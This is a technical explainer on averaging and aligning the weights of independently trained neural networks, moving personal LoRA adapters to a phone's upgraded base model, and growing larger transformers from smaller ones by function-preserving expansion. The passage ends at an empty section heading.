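When Minixhofer and colleagues averaged the predictions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, they had to run all three models for every token. Averaging the weights of two models instead would give a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals and might have the traits of both. Averaging requires matrices of the same shape, so the models need the same architecture and vocabulary size. But even when the shapes match, averaging two good, independently trained models usually produces a useless one.

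### Reordering the hidden units

The smallest example has two hidden units. The function relu returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x) = x$$

The two units multiply the input by 1 and −1, and the output layer multiplies their results by 1 and −1, so the network computes relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. Swapping the units turns both pairs of weights into (−1, 1), and the swapped network computes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which is also x. But averaging the two networks weight by weight gives (0, 0) in both layers, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. In a mixture with a share $\lambda$ of the swapped network, each original weight is multiplied by $1-2\lambda$, and the output is $(1-2\lambda)^2x$, which is x/4 at $\lambda = 1/4$.

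A hidden layer with $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, all of which compute the same function. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector, the new weights are

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it preserves the reordering, which $P^\top$ then undoes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts roughly $10^{3500}$ equivalent versions of a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. The random seed determines which version training reaches. Unit 7 in one network may therefore play the same role as unit 301 in another, so averaging mixes unrelated weights. Real networks also differ in what they have learned, and no reordering can remove those differences.

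### Rotating the activations

Transformers have more of these symmetries. Besides the units in each feed-forward block, one can reorder the attention heads, which work in parallel and add up their results. Each head also compares tokens through the product of two matrices, the queries $W_Q$ and the keys $W_K$. Any invertible matrix $M$ can go between them without changing the product:

$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top = W_QW_K^\top$$

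The two matrices that produce an attention head's output can be transformed in the same way without changing that output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, arrange such symmetries in a hierarchy, from permutations to arbitrary invertible matrices.

Rotations affect the whole model, because they act on the running sum of activations that every layer reads and adds to. Before a layer reads this vector, a step called RMSNorm divides it by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so for a rotation matrix $G$

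$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(hG) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,G$$

One can therefore multiply every matrix that writes to the running sum by $G$, multiply every matrix that reads from it by $G^\top$, and get the same output. RMSNorm's learned scale factors don't prevent this, because one can first multiply them into the next weight matrix. Models with the older LayerNorm allow a similar conversion. If $G=-I$, every matrix that reads or writes the running sum changes sign, so averaging these matrices with the originals gives zero, as in the two-unit network.

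Independent training seems to produce such rotations. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model from EleutherAI, each trained from a different seed. He fitted the rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's and measured how far it was from no rotation. The distance was within 0.1% of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$, the expected value for a random rotation. At this size, the copies' axes were no more alike than chance would make them, but McCann did not test large models.

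Researchers are still completing the list of symmetries. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a symmetry group for complete language models, including the token embeddings, which earlier methods for processing transformer weights left out.

### The loss barrier

To measure how badly averaging fails, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights, $\Theta_A$, to the other, $\Theta_B$, and record the loss $L$ on the way. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two original models:

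$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

Two networks with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A barrier of 0.18 means the perplexity rises by about 20% at the worst point on the line, and a barrier of 3.74 means it becomes 42 times as high.

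### Sharing the start of training

Identical starting weights do not remove the barrier. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of each untrained image classifier and trained both on the same images in different random orders. For all but the smallest network they tried, interpolating between the weights of the two trained copies raised the error to the level of random guessing.

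Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before copying it and training the copies separately. They measured the barrier, which is how much the error rises at weights between those of the two finished copies. They counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points. A ResNet-20, a small image classifier, met this threshold when it was split after 3% of its training. The larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, needed 20%. The shorter training after a late split does not explain the result, because the barriers were the same when copies of two of the networks got a full-length training run after the split. Early training apparently settles something that later training preserves, perhaps including which unit performs which function.

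Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, used this effect with language models. At each of three sizes, from 51 to 355 million parameters, they trained one GPT-2 model for 85% of the planned steps and made 100 copies. They then finished training each copy on a blend of web text, books, mathematics, code and French, with a few blends repeated. Copies trained on different blends moved away from the common model in nearly perpendicular directions, but the researchers could still combine the copies' weights without aligning them first.

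They trained a generator that takes a blend as input and combines the existing models' weights to produce new ones. For blends withheld from the generator's training, the perplexity of the resulting models differed by 4.1 to 5.1% on average from that of models trained on those blends. Using the existing model with the most similar blend gave a difference of 5.8 to 6.0%, so the gain was modest. The step that compressed the weights had also used all 100 models, including the withheld ones. Still, the combined models worked without further training, even though the models they were made from had been trained on quite different data in the last part of their training. The copies had shared far more of their training than Frankle and colleagues' networks had.

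### Matching units with Git Re-Basin

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations account for the whole barrier, so that most networks trained by ordinary gradient descent would be linearly connected once their units were put in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods to search for that order.

The fastest of the three methods is weight matching, which reorders the units of network B to make its weights as similar as possible to those of network A. For a single layer, this is an assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist. But reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that solving all layers together is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm solves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when no layer's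 order changes. It usually takes between seconds and a few minutes and, unlike the other two methods, needs no data. One of those methods pairs units that respond to the same inputs, and the other searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple classifiers of handwritten digits. For ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weight matching removed it only when the networks were much wider than usual. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that greater width would help there too, but did not test this.

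One of their experiments comes close to transferring skills between independently trained networks. They trained two image classifiers on different parts of a 100-class dataset. The first classifier's training data included 80% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 20% of those from the rest, and the second's included the remainder. After weight matching, the averaged network had a lower loss across all 100 classes than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. It also did worse than running both networks and combining their outputs.

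Ainsworth and colleagues report that the method fails in several cases, including narrow networks, networks early in training and some learning rates. It also fails on ConvNeXt, an image architecture with few permutation symmetries. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small networks that no permutation can connect. Ordinary training did not produce those networks, so they do not refute the conjecture, but they show that connectivity depends on how training finds its solutions. For more than two networks, *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging in pairs, because the original algorithm aligns each network with the average of the others, which may itself be a bad network.

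### Aligning independently trained transformers

Permutations only partly align the weights of two transformers. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models, each with six layers and activations of length 512, from scratch on the same collection of books. They first matched the weights using rotations as well as permutations, then used gradient descent to adjust these transformations so that averages near an equal mix of the two models' weights had lower loss.

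| Alignment | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.35 |
| Matching units by their activations | 4.04 |
| Refined by gradient descent, permutations only | 1.58 |
| Weight matching with rotations | 1.57 |
| Refined by gradient descent, with rotations | 0.41 |

The remaining barrier of 0.41 raises the perplexity by about half. With small image transformers, the same method reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero. The refinement left the permutations almost unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation.

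Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their method handles rotations and scaling of the running sum, the order of heads and feed-forward units, and the invertible matrices inside each head. It transforms both models instead of fitting one to the other. They prove that transforming only one model could always achieve the same result. Transforming both makes the search easier, however, and for Pythia-160M it lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

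Li and Shen measured the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns below give the perplexity of the two original models and the highest perplexity between them after alignment.

| Pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Original models | Worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
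| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The Pythia pairs are an easy case, because one model in each pair learned from a text collection called the Pile and the other from the same collection without its duplicates. The Hugging Face models learned from different collections, the Pile and FineWeb-Edu, and more than twice as much of the barrier remained. Averaging the OLMo pair gave a still worse result, a model with more than four times the perplexity of either original. Li and Shen suggest that data, initialization and the course of training all contribute, but their experiments do not separate these causes.

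Weight matching alone, which takes little compute, did not help with these larger models. It left the barrier for Pythia-1B at 4.75, slightly above the 4.60 without alignment. The reductions in the table came from gradient descent on WikiText, which took about a day on four GPUs for the largest models.

Training the transformations on WikiText probably also makes the barriers look smaller than they are. A tenth of the way between the aligned Pythia-6.9B models, the perplexity is 9.7, well below the 13 at either end. The transformations cannot change the original models, but gradient descent can choose them so that the mixtures suit WikiText. If the midpoint received a similar benefit, comparing it with the unadapted originals hides part of the damage from averaging. The loss at the midpoint is 0.48 higher than at the mixture with a perplexity of 9.7, but only 0.18 higher than at the originals.

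Tests of other skills support this suspicion. Li and Shen tested the original and averaged Pythia-1B models on everyday physics (PIQA), science (SciQ) and school science exams (ARC-Easy).

| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Average without alignment | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Average after alignment | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. Alignment recovered most of the loss on SciQ but little on the other two tests, even though the barrier on WikiText was only 0.23. Li and Shen suggest more training data for the alignment might help. Their averaged model is still worse than the two original networks at skills both had, and they did not test whether it could combine skills that only one of them had.

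### Merging within a lineage

Fine-tuned versions of one base model mostly avoid these problems. Each starts with the same order of units and the same axes, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb them. Much of this correspondence can survive even long further training, as it apparently did in Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2. Wortsman and colleagues set a record on ImageNet in 2022 by averaging many fine-tuned models, as Ainsworth and colleagues recount. However, sharing a base model doesn't always prevent barriers, since Juneja and colleagues found them between some fine-tuned models in the same year.

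Developers can make independently trained networks easier to merge if they plan for it in advance. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes an earlier design that fixes some of each unit's weights before training, so that the units are no longer interchangeable. Such networks can be linearly connected without first aligning their units, but the design doesn't help with models that already exist.

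To merge two independently trained networks, a developer has to align them and test the result on the skills that matter, because neither a shared architecture nor a low loss barrier on one kind of text shows that the skills survived. The evidence that merging works is weakest for large models trained on different data, where merging would be most useful. Transferring only the weight change from fine-tuning does not avoid the problem, because that change also depends on how the original model's weights are arranged. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) therefore transfers the effect of fine-tuning on the activations and computes new weight changes for the receiving model.

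## Moving a personal LoRA adapter to a phone's new base model

A LoRA adapter is a change to a base model's weights, and it is useful only as long as that model stays in use. On a phone, the vendor decides when to replace the model. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and it ties each adapter to one version of the model. An app developer whose adapter stops working can train a new one on a server. A personal adapter is harder to replace, because the phone trained it on private data and may have deleted the labels.

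Chen and colleagues study this problem using film tags from 19 users in LaMP, a public benchmark. Each user tagged between 92 and 251 films, choosing one of 15 tags for each, such as "dark comedy" or "violence". The vendor first teaches the model the task by training an adapter on 1,013 films that other people tagged. Further training on three quarters of a user's films turns this into a personal adapter, and the remaining quarter is used for testing. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, personal adapters predict 58.9% of the tags correctly. If the vendor then replaces the base model with Qwen3.5-4B and supplies only its own adapter, accuracy falls to 46.7%, a loss of about 12 points that a successful transfer has to prevent.

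### Why the old adapter does not load

The configurations of the models show most of the obstacles.

| Upgrade | Layers | Layers with linear attention | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 28 to 24 | 0 to 18 | 151,936 to 248,320 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 36 to 32 | 0 to 24 | 151,936 to 248,320 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32 in both | none in either | 32,064 to 200,064 |

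An adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has a pair of matrices, $B$ and $A$, for every weight matrix it changes in each of the 28 layers. These pairs contain 17.4 million numbers, or 35 megabytes. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, so four of the old layers have no counterpart, and it is not obvious which four. In 18 of the 24 layers, Alibaba replaced standard attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. These layers lack the query, key and value matrices that the old adapter modifies. The feed-forward matrices keep their shape, but they belong to a different network.

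The larger vocabulary doesn't stop the adapter from loading, because the adapter doesn't change the embedding table. It causes problems later, when the phone compares the two models' token probabilities.

Phi-4-mini has the same number of layers and the same width as Phi-3.5-mini, but Microsoft reorganized the attention heads, so the matrix that produces queries, keys and values has a different shape. Chen and colleagues copied only the parts of the adapter that still fit. Compared with using no adapter, this changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

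### Why loading is not enough

Some updates keep the architecture. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for example, has the same layers and vocabulary as Qwen3-4B, but Alibaba changed its weights through further training. The old personal adapter loads without an error, but it works much worse than before.

| Adapter on the updated model | Accuracy | Previously correct answers now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old personal adapter, copied | 51.6% | 23% |
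| Vendor's new adapter | 44.5% | 37% |
| Personal adapter retrained with labels | 58.3% | 17% |
| Personal adapter distilled from the old model | 58.1% | 13% |

Copying lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points and left 18 of the 19 users worse off. The 23% is less alarming given that even retraining with the user's labels turned 17% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The copied adapter still scored 7 points higher than the vendor's, so it kept about half of the benefit of personalization.

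The loss occurs because the update changes the activations that the adapter receives. When a layer receives an activation $x$, the adapter adds $BAx$ to the layer's output. Each row of $A$ measures how strongly one direction is present in $x$, and $B$ turns these measurements into a correction. Training fitted $A$ to the old base model's activations, but the updated model produces a different activation for the same film.

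Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, and the adapter's $A$ is the single row (1, 0). Films that the user calls dark comedies give the activation (2, 0), and other films give (0, 2). $Ax$ is then 2 for the dark comedies and 0 for the rest, so the adapter corrects only the dark comedies, as it should. If further training rotates the activations by about 37 degrees, they become (1.6, 1.2) and (−1.2, 1.6), and the same $A$ gives 1.6 and −1.2. The correction for dark comedies is now weaker, and the other films get one they don't need. The updated model may still work perfectly without the adapter, because its own weights changed along with its activations.

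Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, saw a similar partial loss with an adapter for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They trained Llama 3.1-8B further in four stages, on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and then news, and tested the old adapter after each stage. It always did worse than on the original model, but better than the updated model with no adapter. Beating the updated model is a low bar, because in their main experiments the updated Llama models scored about 24% on MMLU without an adapter, and guessing among four answers would give 25%. The damage did not simply grow with further training, since the adapter did best after the fourth stage.

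An old adapter can also serve as a starting point for new training. Xu and colleagues' method starts from a weighted sum of the old adapter and the change in the base model, choosing the weights by trying different values on 512 labelled examples. After fine-tuning, it averaged 89.9% over six tasks, compared with 89.2% for fine-tuning an unmodified copy of the old adapter and 88.8% for training a new adapter from scratch. The gain in speed was larger. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the method reached 91% in 28,802 seconds, while training from scratch took 255,328. But Xu and colleagues simulated the base model's updates by training rank-64 LoRA adapters, and a vendor's real update may change the model in more ways.

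Chen and colleagues found no such benefit for the real Qwen update. Starting from the copied adapter instead of the vendor's new one made labelled retraining 1.0 point worse and distillation 5.1 points worse. The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues compared the copied adapter with an untrained one, while the vendor's adapter was already trained for the task and fits the new model.

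### Translating the activations before the adapter reads them

If the old adapter fails because the activations have moved, one remedy is to move them back. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, did this for adapters from Qwen2.5-7B, which they wanted to use in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that Alibaba built from it to handle images as well as text. At each place where an adapter reads, they fitted a linear map by ridge regression on the two models' activations for the same text, $X_{\text{old}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$. It turns new activations into approximate old ones:

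$$T = (X_{\text{new}}^\top X_{\text{new}} + \lambda I)^{-1} X_{\text{new}}^\top X_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Because $A$ is the matrix that reads activations, one can multiply the translation into it:

$$A' = A\,T^\top$$

In the two-entry example, $T^\top$ undoes the rotation and $A'$ is the row (0.8, 0.6), which gives 2 for the dark comedies and 0 for the other films, as before the update. $A'$ has the same shape as $A$, so the result is an ordinary adapter. $T$ depends only on the two base models, so the same matrix works for every adapter moved between them.

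Dinh and colleagues leave $B$ unchanged when they translate the adapter, although the later layers that use its output have also changed. They don't expect the translated adapter to work without further training, so they keep $T$ fixed in front of $A$, fine-tune $A$ and $B$ on labelled examples of a new task, and then multiply $T$ into $A$.

Translating the old adapter and then fine-tuning it raised average accuracy on ten text tasks to 83.3%, from 82.2% for a new adapter with random starting weights. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.1 to 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the old adapter without translation was tested in only one of the four task orders, where it reached 83.00%, compared with 83.66% with translation. The translation helps a little, but these figures come from one pair of closely related models and one random seed. They also don't show how much of a trait survives without fine-tuning.

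The regression pairs activations at the same token positions and in matching layers, so the models must have the same tokenizer and layer layout. An update like Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 keeps both, but they changed between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

### Projecting adapters without data

GRAFT needs text to run through both models. A group of methods tries to do without text or training and works only from the weights of the two base models. These methods use the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

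$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the matrix's input directions, the columns of $U$ are its output directions, and the numbers in $\Sigma$ are how strongly the matrix maps each input direction to its corresponding output direction.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, designed an adapter that can be moved between base models. It changes only the strengths of a base model's leading directions, and is transferred by projecting it onto the new model's directions. They demonstrated it mainly on Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. In one test, the transferred adapter scored 0.307 for image quality, compared with 0.296 for one trained directly on the target model. The same projection lowered an ordinary LoRA adapter's score from 0.315 to 0.247. Their transferability measure suggests that moving adapters between different model families would be harder.

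A follow-up method, ProLoRA, handles ordinary adapters by also projecting the part of the update that lies outside the directions the base model's weights use. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested it on adapters for drawing a particular object or animal. On a measure of image similarity, the target model scored 0.352 without an adapter, 0.475 with a plain copy, 0.501 with ProLoRA and 0.539 after training. Plain copying achieved about two thirds of the gain from training, and ProLoRA achieved about four fifths.

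Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, apply the idea to language models from different families. They take the 320 leading directions of a source weight matrix, $U_s$ and $V_s$, and of the matching target matrix, $U_t$ and $V_t$. They then look for a matrix $P$ that maps the source's output directions onto the target's:

$$\hat P = \arg\min_P \lVert P U_s - U_t \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde U = \hat P U_s$$

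The same step for the input directions gives $\tilde V$, and the old update $\Delta W_s$ becomes

$$\Delta W_t = \tilde U \tilde U^\top \Delta W_s\, \tilde V \tilde V^\top$$

The least-squares step looks as if it finds out how the two models correspond, but it has an exact solution for any two models. The columns of $U_s$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $U_s^\top U_s = I$. Choosing $P = U_t U_s^\top$ gives

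$$P U_s = U_t U_s^\top U_s = U_t$$

The error is zero even if the models have nothing in common. The aligned basis $\tilde U$ is just the target's own basis $U_t$, and likewise $\tilde V = V_t$. The source model's weights therefore drop out of the calculation, which becomes

$$\Delta W_t = U_t U_t^\top \Delta W_s\, V_t V_t^\top$$

This formula keeps the part of the old update that lies in the target's leading directions and deletes the rest. If the target's activations are a rotated version of the source's, as they can be after independent training, the formula does not undo the rotation. The product is also defined only if the source and target matrices have the same shape. The four models that Xia and colleagues tested have activations of length 3,072, 2,304, 2,048 and 1,536, so their experiments must have used a step missing from the published formula.

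There is a similar formula that works for any shapes. It expresses the update in the source's directions and rebuilds it in the target's:

$$\Delta W_t = U_t \left(U_s^\top \Delta W_s V_s\right) V_t^\top$$

But it assumes that a given direction, such as the tenth, has the same meaning in both models. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues tried this with a LoRA-X adapter, the image quality score was 0.124 instead of 0.307.

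The test results for Cross-LoRA don't show whether it transfers skills. Xia and colleagues report that transferred adapters improved on the base model's score by 0.848% on average, compared with 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the target model. The 16 individual results in their table average 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones. Either way, direct training improved scores so little that a method that transferred nothing would do almost as well on these tests as one that transferred everything. Film tagging is a better test because personalization raises scores by 12 to 15 points there.

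Direct training helped most on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Direct training raised Llama 3.2-3B's score from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the transferred adapter raised it only to 56.7%. For the other three models, the transferred adapters changed the score by 0.3% or less.

The best evidence for the method comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The transferred adapters raised Llama's score from 68.4% to 70.7% and Gemma 2 2B's from 71.4% to 75.2%, which is higher than Gemma's directly trained adapter scored. Resizing the old adapter without the rest of the method did not improve Llama's score on this test. However, these two gains make up four fifths of the total gain across all 16 results. Transferring an unrelated adapter the same way would show whether such gains come from the skill or from a small change to the model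 that happens to help.

Chen and colleagues also ran a simple check on LoRASuite, another method that computes a new adapter from the old one and the two models' weights. They used it to map an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini onto the same model, which should change nothing, but the user's accuracy fell by 25.8 points. The published formula greatly enlarges the update because it uses transposed weight matrices where it needs inverses. With inverses, the adapter was almost unchanged and only one prediction differed.

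For the actual upgrade to Phi-4-mini, Chen and colleagues tested only the published formula, which they implemented themselves because the released code did not support these models. The new model scored 8.9% with the mapped adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. They note that in LoRASuite's own experiments, adding a mapped adapter changed the new model's score by no more than a point until further training improved the adapter.

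### Training a new adapter on the old model's answers

Heirloom keeps the old adapter on the old base model. The phone still has this base model at the time of the upgrade, and with the adapter attached, it can predict the user's tags. The phone runs the model on up to 128 stored film descriptions without their tags. For each film, it takes the logit of the first token of each of the 15 tags and applies softmax to only these logits, which gives a probability for every tag.

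The phone then unloads the old model and loads the new one. It trains a new personal adapter, starting from the vendor's adapter, to reproduce the stored probabilities, with the KL divergence as the loss. The 15 tags begin with 15 different tokens in each vocabulary, so the phone compares 15 probabilities per film and doesn't need to align the two full vocabularies.

The table shows the percentage of tags the models predicted correctly.

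| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with vendor's adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Distilled from old model with vendor's adapter | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Distilled from old personal model, invented films | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Distilled from old personal model, stored films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
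| Retrained with the user's labels | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

With stored films, distillation came within 1.7 points of labelled retraining in all three upgrades and roughly matched the old personal model. The personal adapter was essential. When Chen and colleagues used the same films but the teacher was the old model with the vendor's adapter, accuracy stayed at about 43%.

Part of this success comes from using the same films the old model was trained on. On these films it mostly reproduces the user's own tags, so its answers are close to a copy of the deleted labels. This also means that deleting the labels protects the user less than it might seem. A harder test uses 512 film descriptions that the new model invents. Neither the user nor the old model has seen them, so the old model has to apply what it learned about the user's taste. Distillation on these descriptions still closed more than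 four fifths of the gap between the vendor's adapter and the old personal model.

The student scored 1.8 to 3.3 points lower when it trained on hard labels, which keep only the old model's top-ranked tag. The method also preserves the old model's mistakes. On the smaller Qwen upgrade, retraining corrected more of the old errors, but it turned 21% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 14% for this method.

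Distillation did less well on two other tasks. In one, Chen and colleagues had 100 users' models predict star ratings from product reviews, with 450 training reviews per user. When limited to 128 stored reviews, the distilled Qwen3.5-4B scored 72.9%, compared with 73.8% for the old model and 75.1% after retraining on the full labelled history. With all 450 reviews, the distilled model reached 74.5%. In the other task, ten other users' models wrote news headlines. The student trained on headlines the old model had written, because an open-ended answer has no short list of options to compare. On a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the user's real headlines, the distilled Qwen3.5-4B scored 13.6, compared with 13.4 for the old model and 14.6 after labelled retraining.

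On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving a typical user's film tags to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery. Retraining on labelled data took 10 minutes and about 5%, because it needed fewer passes over the data. Using invented films would take over two hours and an estimated 69%. The phone has to load the two base models one after the other because only 2.2 gigabytes of memory remain free while it trains the new model, and the old model's weights take up 3.9 gigabytes.

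Trans-LoRA, an earlier method from 2024, also trains a new adapter on the old model's answers. As Xia and colleagues describe it, the old model with its adapter generates synthetic data, and the new model trains on this data for about as long as the original adapter took to train. Trans-LoRA also trains a classifier to discard synthetic inputs that don't resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues applied a version of this filter to Heirloom's invented films, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

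### Translating many users' prompts at once

A company that stores its users' data on a server has another option. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent each user by a soft prompt, a learned vector inserted into the model's input among the token vectors. Like an adapter, a soft prompt fits only the model it was trained with. The researchers trained a small neural network on labelled ratings from some users to translate old prompts into prompts for the new model, then applied it to everyone's prompts.

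In one test, prompts trained for about 30,000 Amazon reviewers were translated from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a three-billion-parameter one. Training the translator on 2,000 users took about half an hour, while retraining every prompt took 24 hours. The typical error in predicting a rating of one to five stars was 0.932 with the translated prompts and 0.941 with the retrained ones. The translation also worked through a chain of five models from different families without errors building up.

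The old prompts may not account for all of the advantage over retraining, though. The translator has 88 million parameters and learns from many users' ratings, so it may also learn how people rate products in general. Training it with each user's prompts swapped for someone else's would separate the two effects.

### Moved weights and relearned behaviour

LoRA-X, ProLoRA, Cross-LoRA and LoRASuite's mapping step compute new weights directly from old ones. This works to some extent between closely related image models. For language models, LoRASuite failed the film-tagging test, and Cross-LoRA's benchmarks leave too little room to judge whether it works. GRAFT and ReLoRA also move weights but then train them on labelled examples, so the old adapter mainly gives the training a better start. Zhao and colleagues' translator moves each user's stored vector, but it also needs labels to learn the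 translation.

Heirloom and Trans-LoRA train a new adapter on the old model's behaviour instead of moving weights from the old adapter. Heirloom is the only one of these methods with clear evidence that a personal trait survived a change of layers, attention type and vocabulary without the user's labels. For Heirloom to work, the phone must record the old model's answers to questions before the vendor deletes that model.

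## Growing a larger model from a smaller trained one

A larger model can't load a smaller model's weights because its matrices have different shapes. But the developer can choose the larger model's initial weights so that it computes exactly what the smaller one does. Researchers call this function-preserving expansion. They use it mainly to save compute, since the larger model doesn't have to relearn what the smaller one learned. It also transfers the smaller model's traits to a different architecture without using a teacher model's answers or a fitted map.

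### Copying a unit and adding a layer

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced the method for deep networks. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 4h_2$$

For the input (1, 2), the hidden units give 1 and 5, and the output is 2 + 20 = 22. To widen the network, we add a third unit, $h_3$, with the same incoming weights as $h_2$, so it also gives 5. If both copies had the outgoing weight 4, the output would rise to 42. Halving the outgoing weight of each copy restores it:

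$$y = 2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 5 = 22$$

This works for every input, because $h_3$ always equals $h_2$ and $2h_2 + 2h_3 = 4h_2$. If a unit ends up with $c$ copies, each gets the old outgoing weight divided by $c$.

A new layer can start as the identity, with 1s on the diagonal of its weight matrix and 0s elsewhere. The hidden values are never negative after the first relu, so a second relu doesn't change them, and the new layer passes on 1 and 5 unchanged. Not every activation function allows this. The logistic sigmoid, for example, would turn 0.5 into 0.62.

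Chen and colleagues tested both steps on image classifiers. In one test, they started with a network that had about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers and widened it to full size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a full-sized network trained from random weights, but sooner.

### Expanding a transformer

Adding depth is easier in a transformer, because each layer just adds its output to a running sum. A new layer whose output matrices are all zeros adds nothing. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) uses zeros this way for six kinds of growth and proves that each preserves the model's function exactly.

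| What grows | New weights that start at zero | Correction to old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward width | Those leading out of the new units | None |
| Number of attention heads | Those leading out of the new heads | None |
| Size of each head's output | Those leading out of the new entries | None |
| Size of queries and keys | Those producing the new key entries | Larger key weights |
| Embedding width | Those writing to the new entries | Smaller normalization scale |
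| Number of layers | Those leading out of the new blocks | None |

Attention divides the dot product of each query and key by the square root of their dimension. If the dimension doubles, the developer multiplies the old key weights by $\sqrt{2}$ to compensate.

Embedding width is the most awkward to change, because it affects every layer and the normalization steps between them. For example, RMSNorm divides the activation (3, 4) by its root-mean-square size, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). If we pad the activation to (3, 4, 0, 0), the sum of squares stays the same but is averaged over twice as many entries, so the size falls to 2.5 and the result becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Gesmundo and Maile correct for this by multiplying the learned scale factors by $\sqrt{h/\hat h}$, where $h$ and $\hat h$ are the old and new widths. Here that factor is 0.71, which restores the original values of 0.85 and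 1.13.

The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so no scaling factor can correct for the padding. The mean of (3, 4) is 3.5, so subtracting it makes the first entry negative. Padding with two zeros lowers the mean to 1.75, and the first entry stays positive. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) proves that most earlier growth methods did not strictly preserve the smaller model's function, either at layer normalization or when they added layers.

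### Why exact copies stay copies

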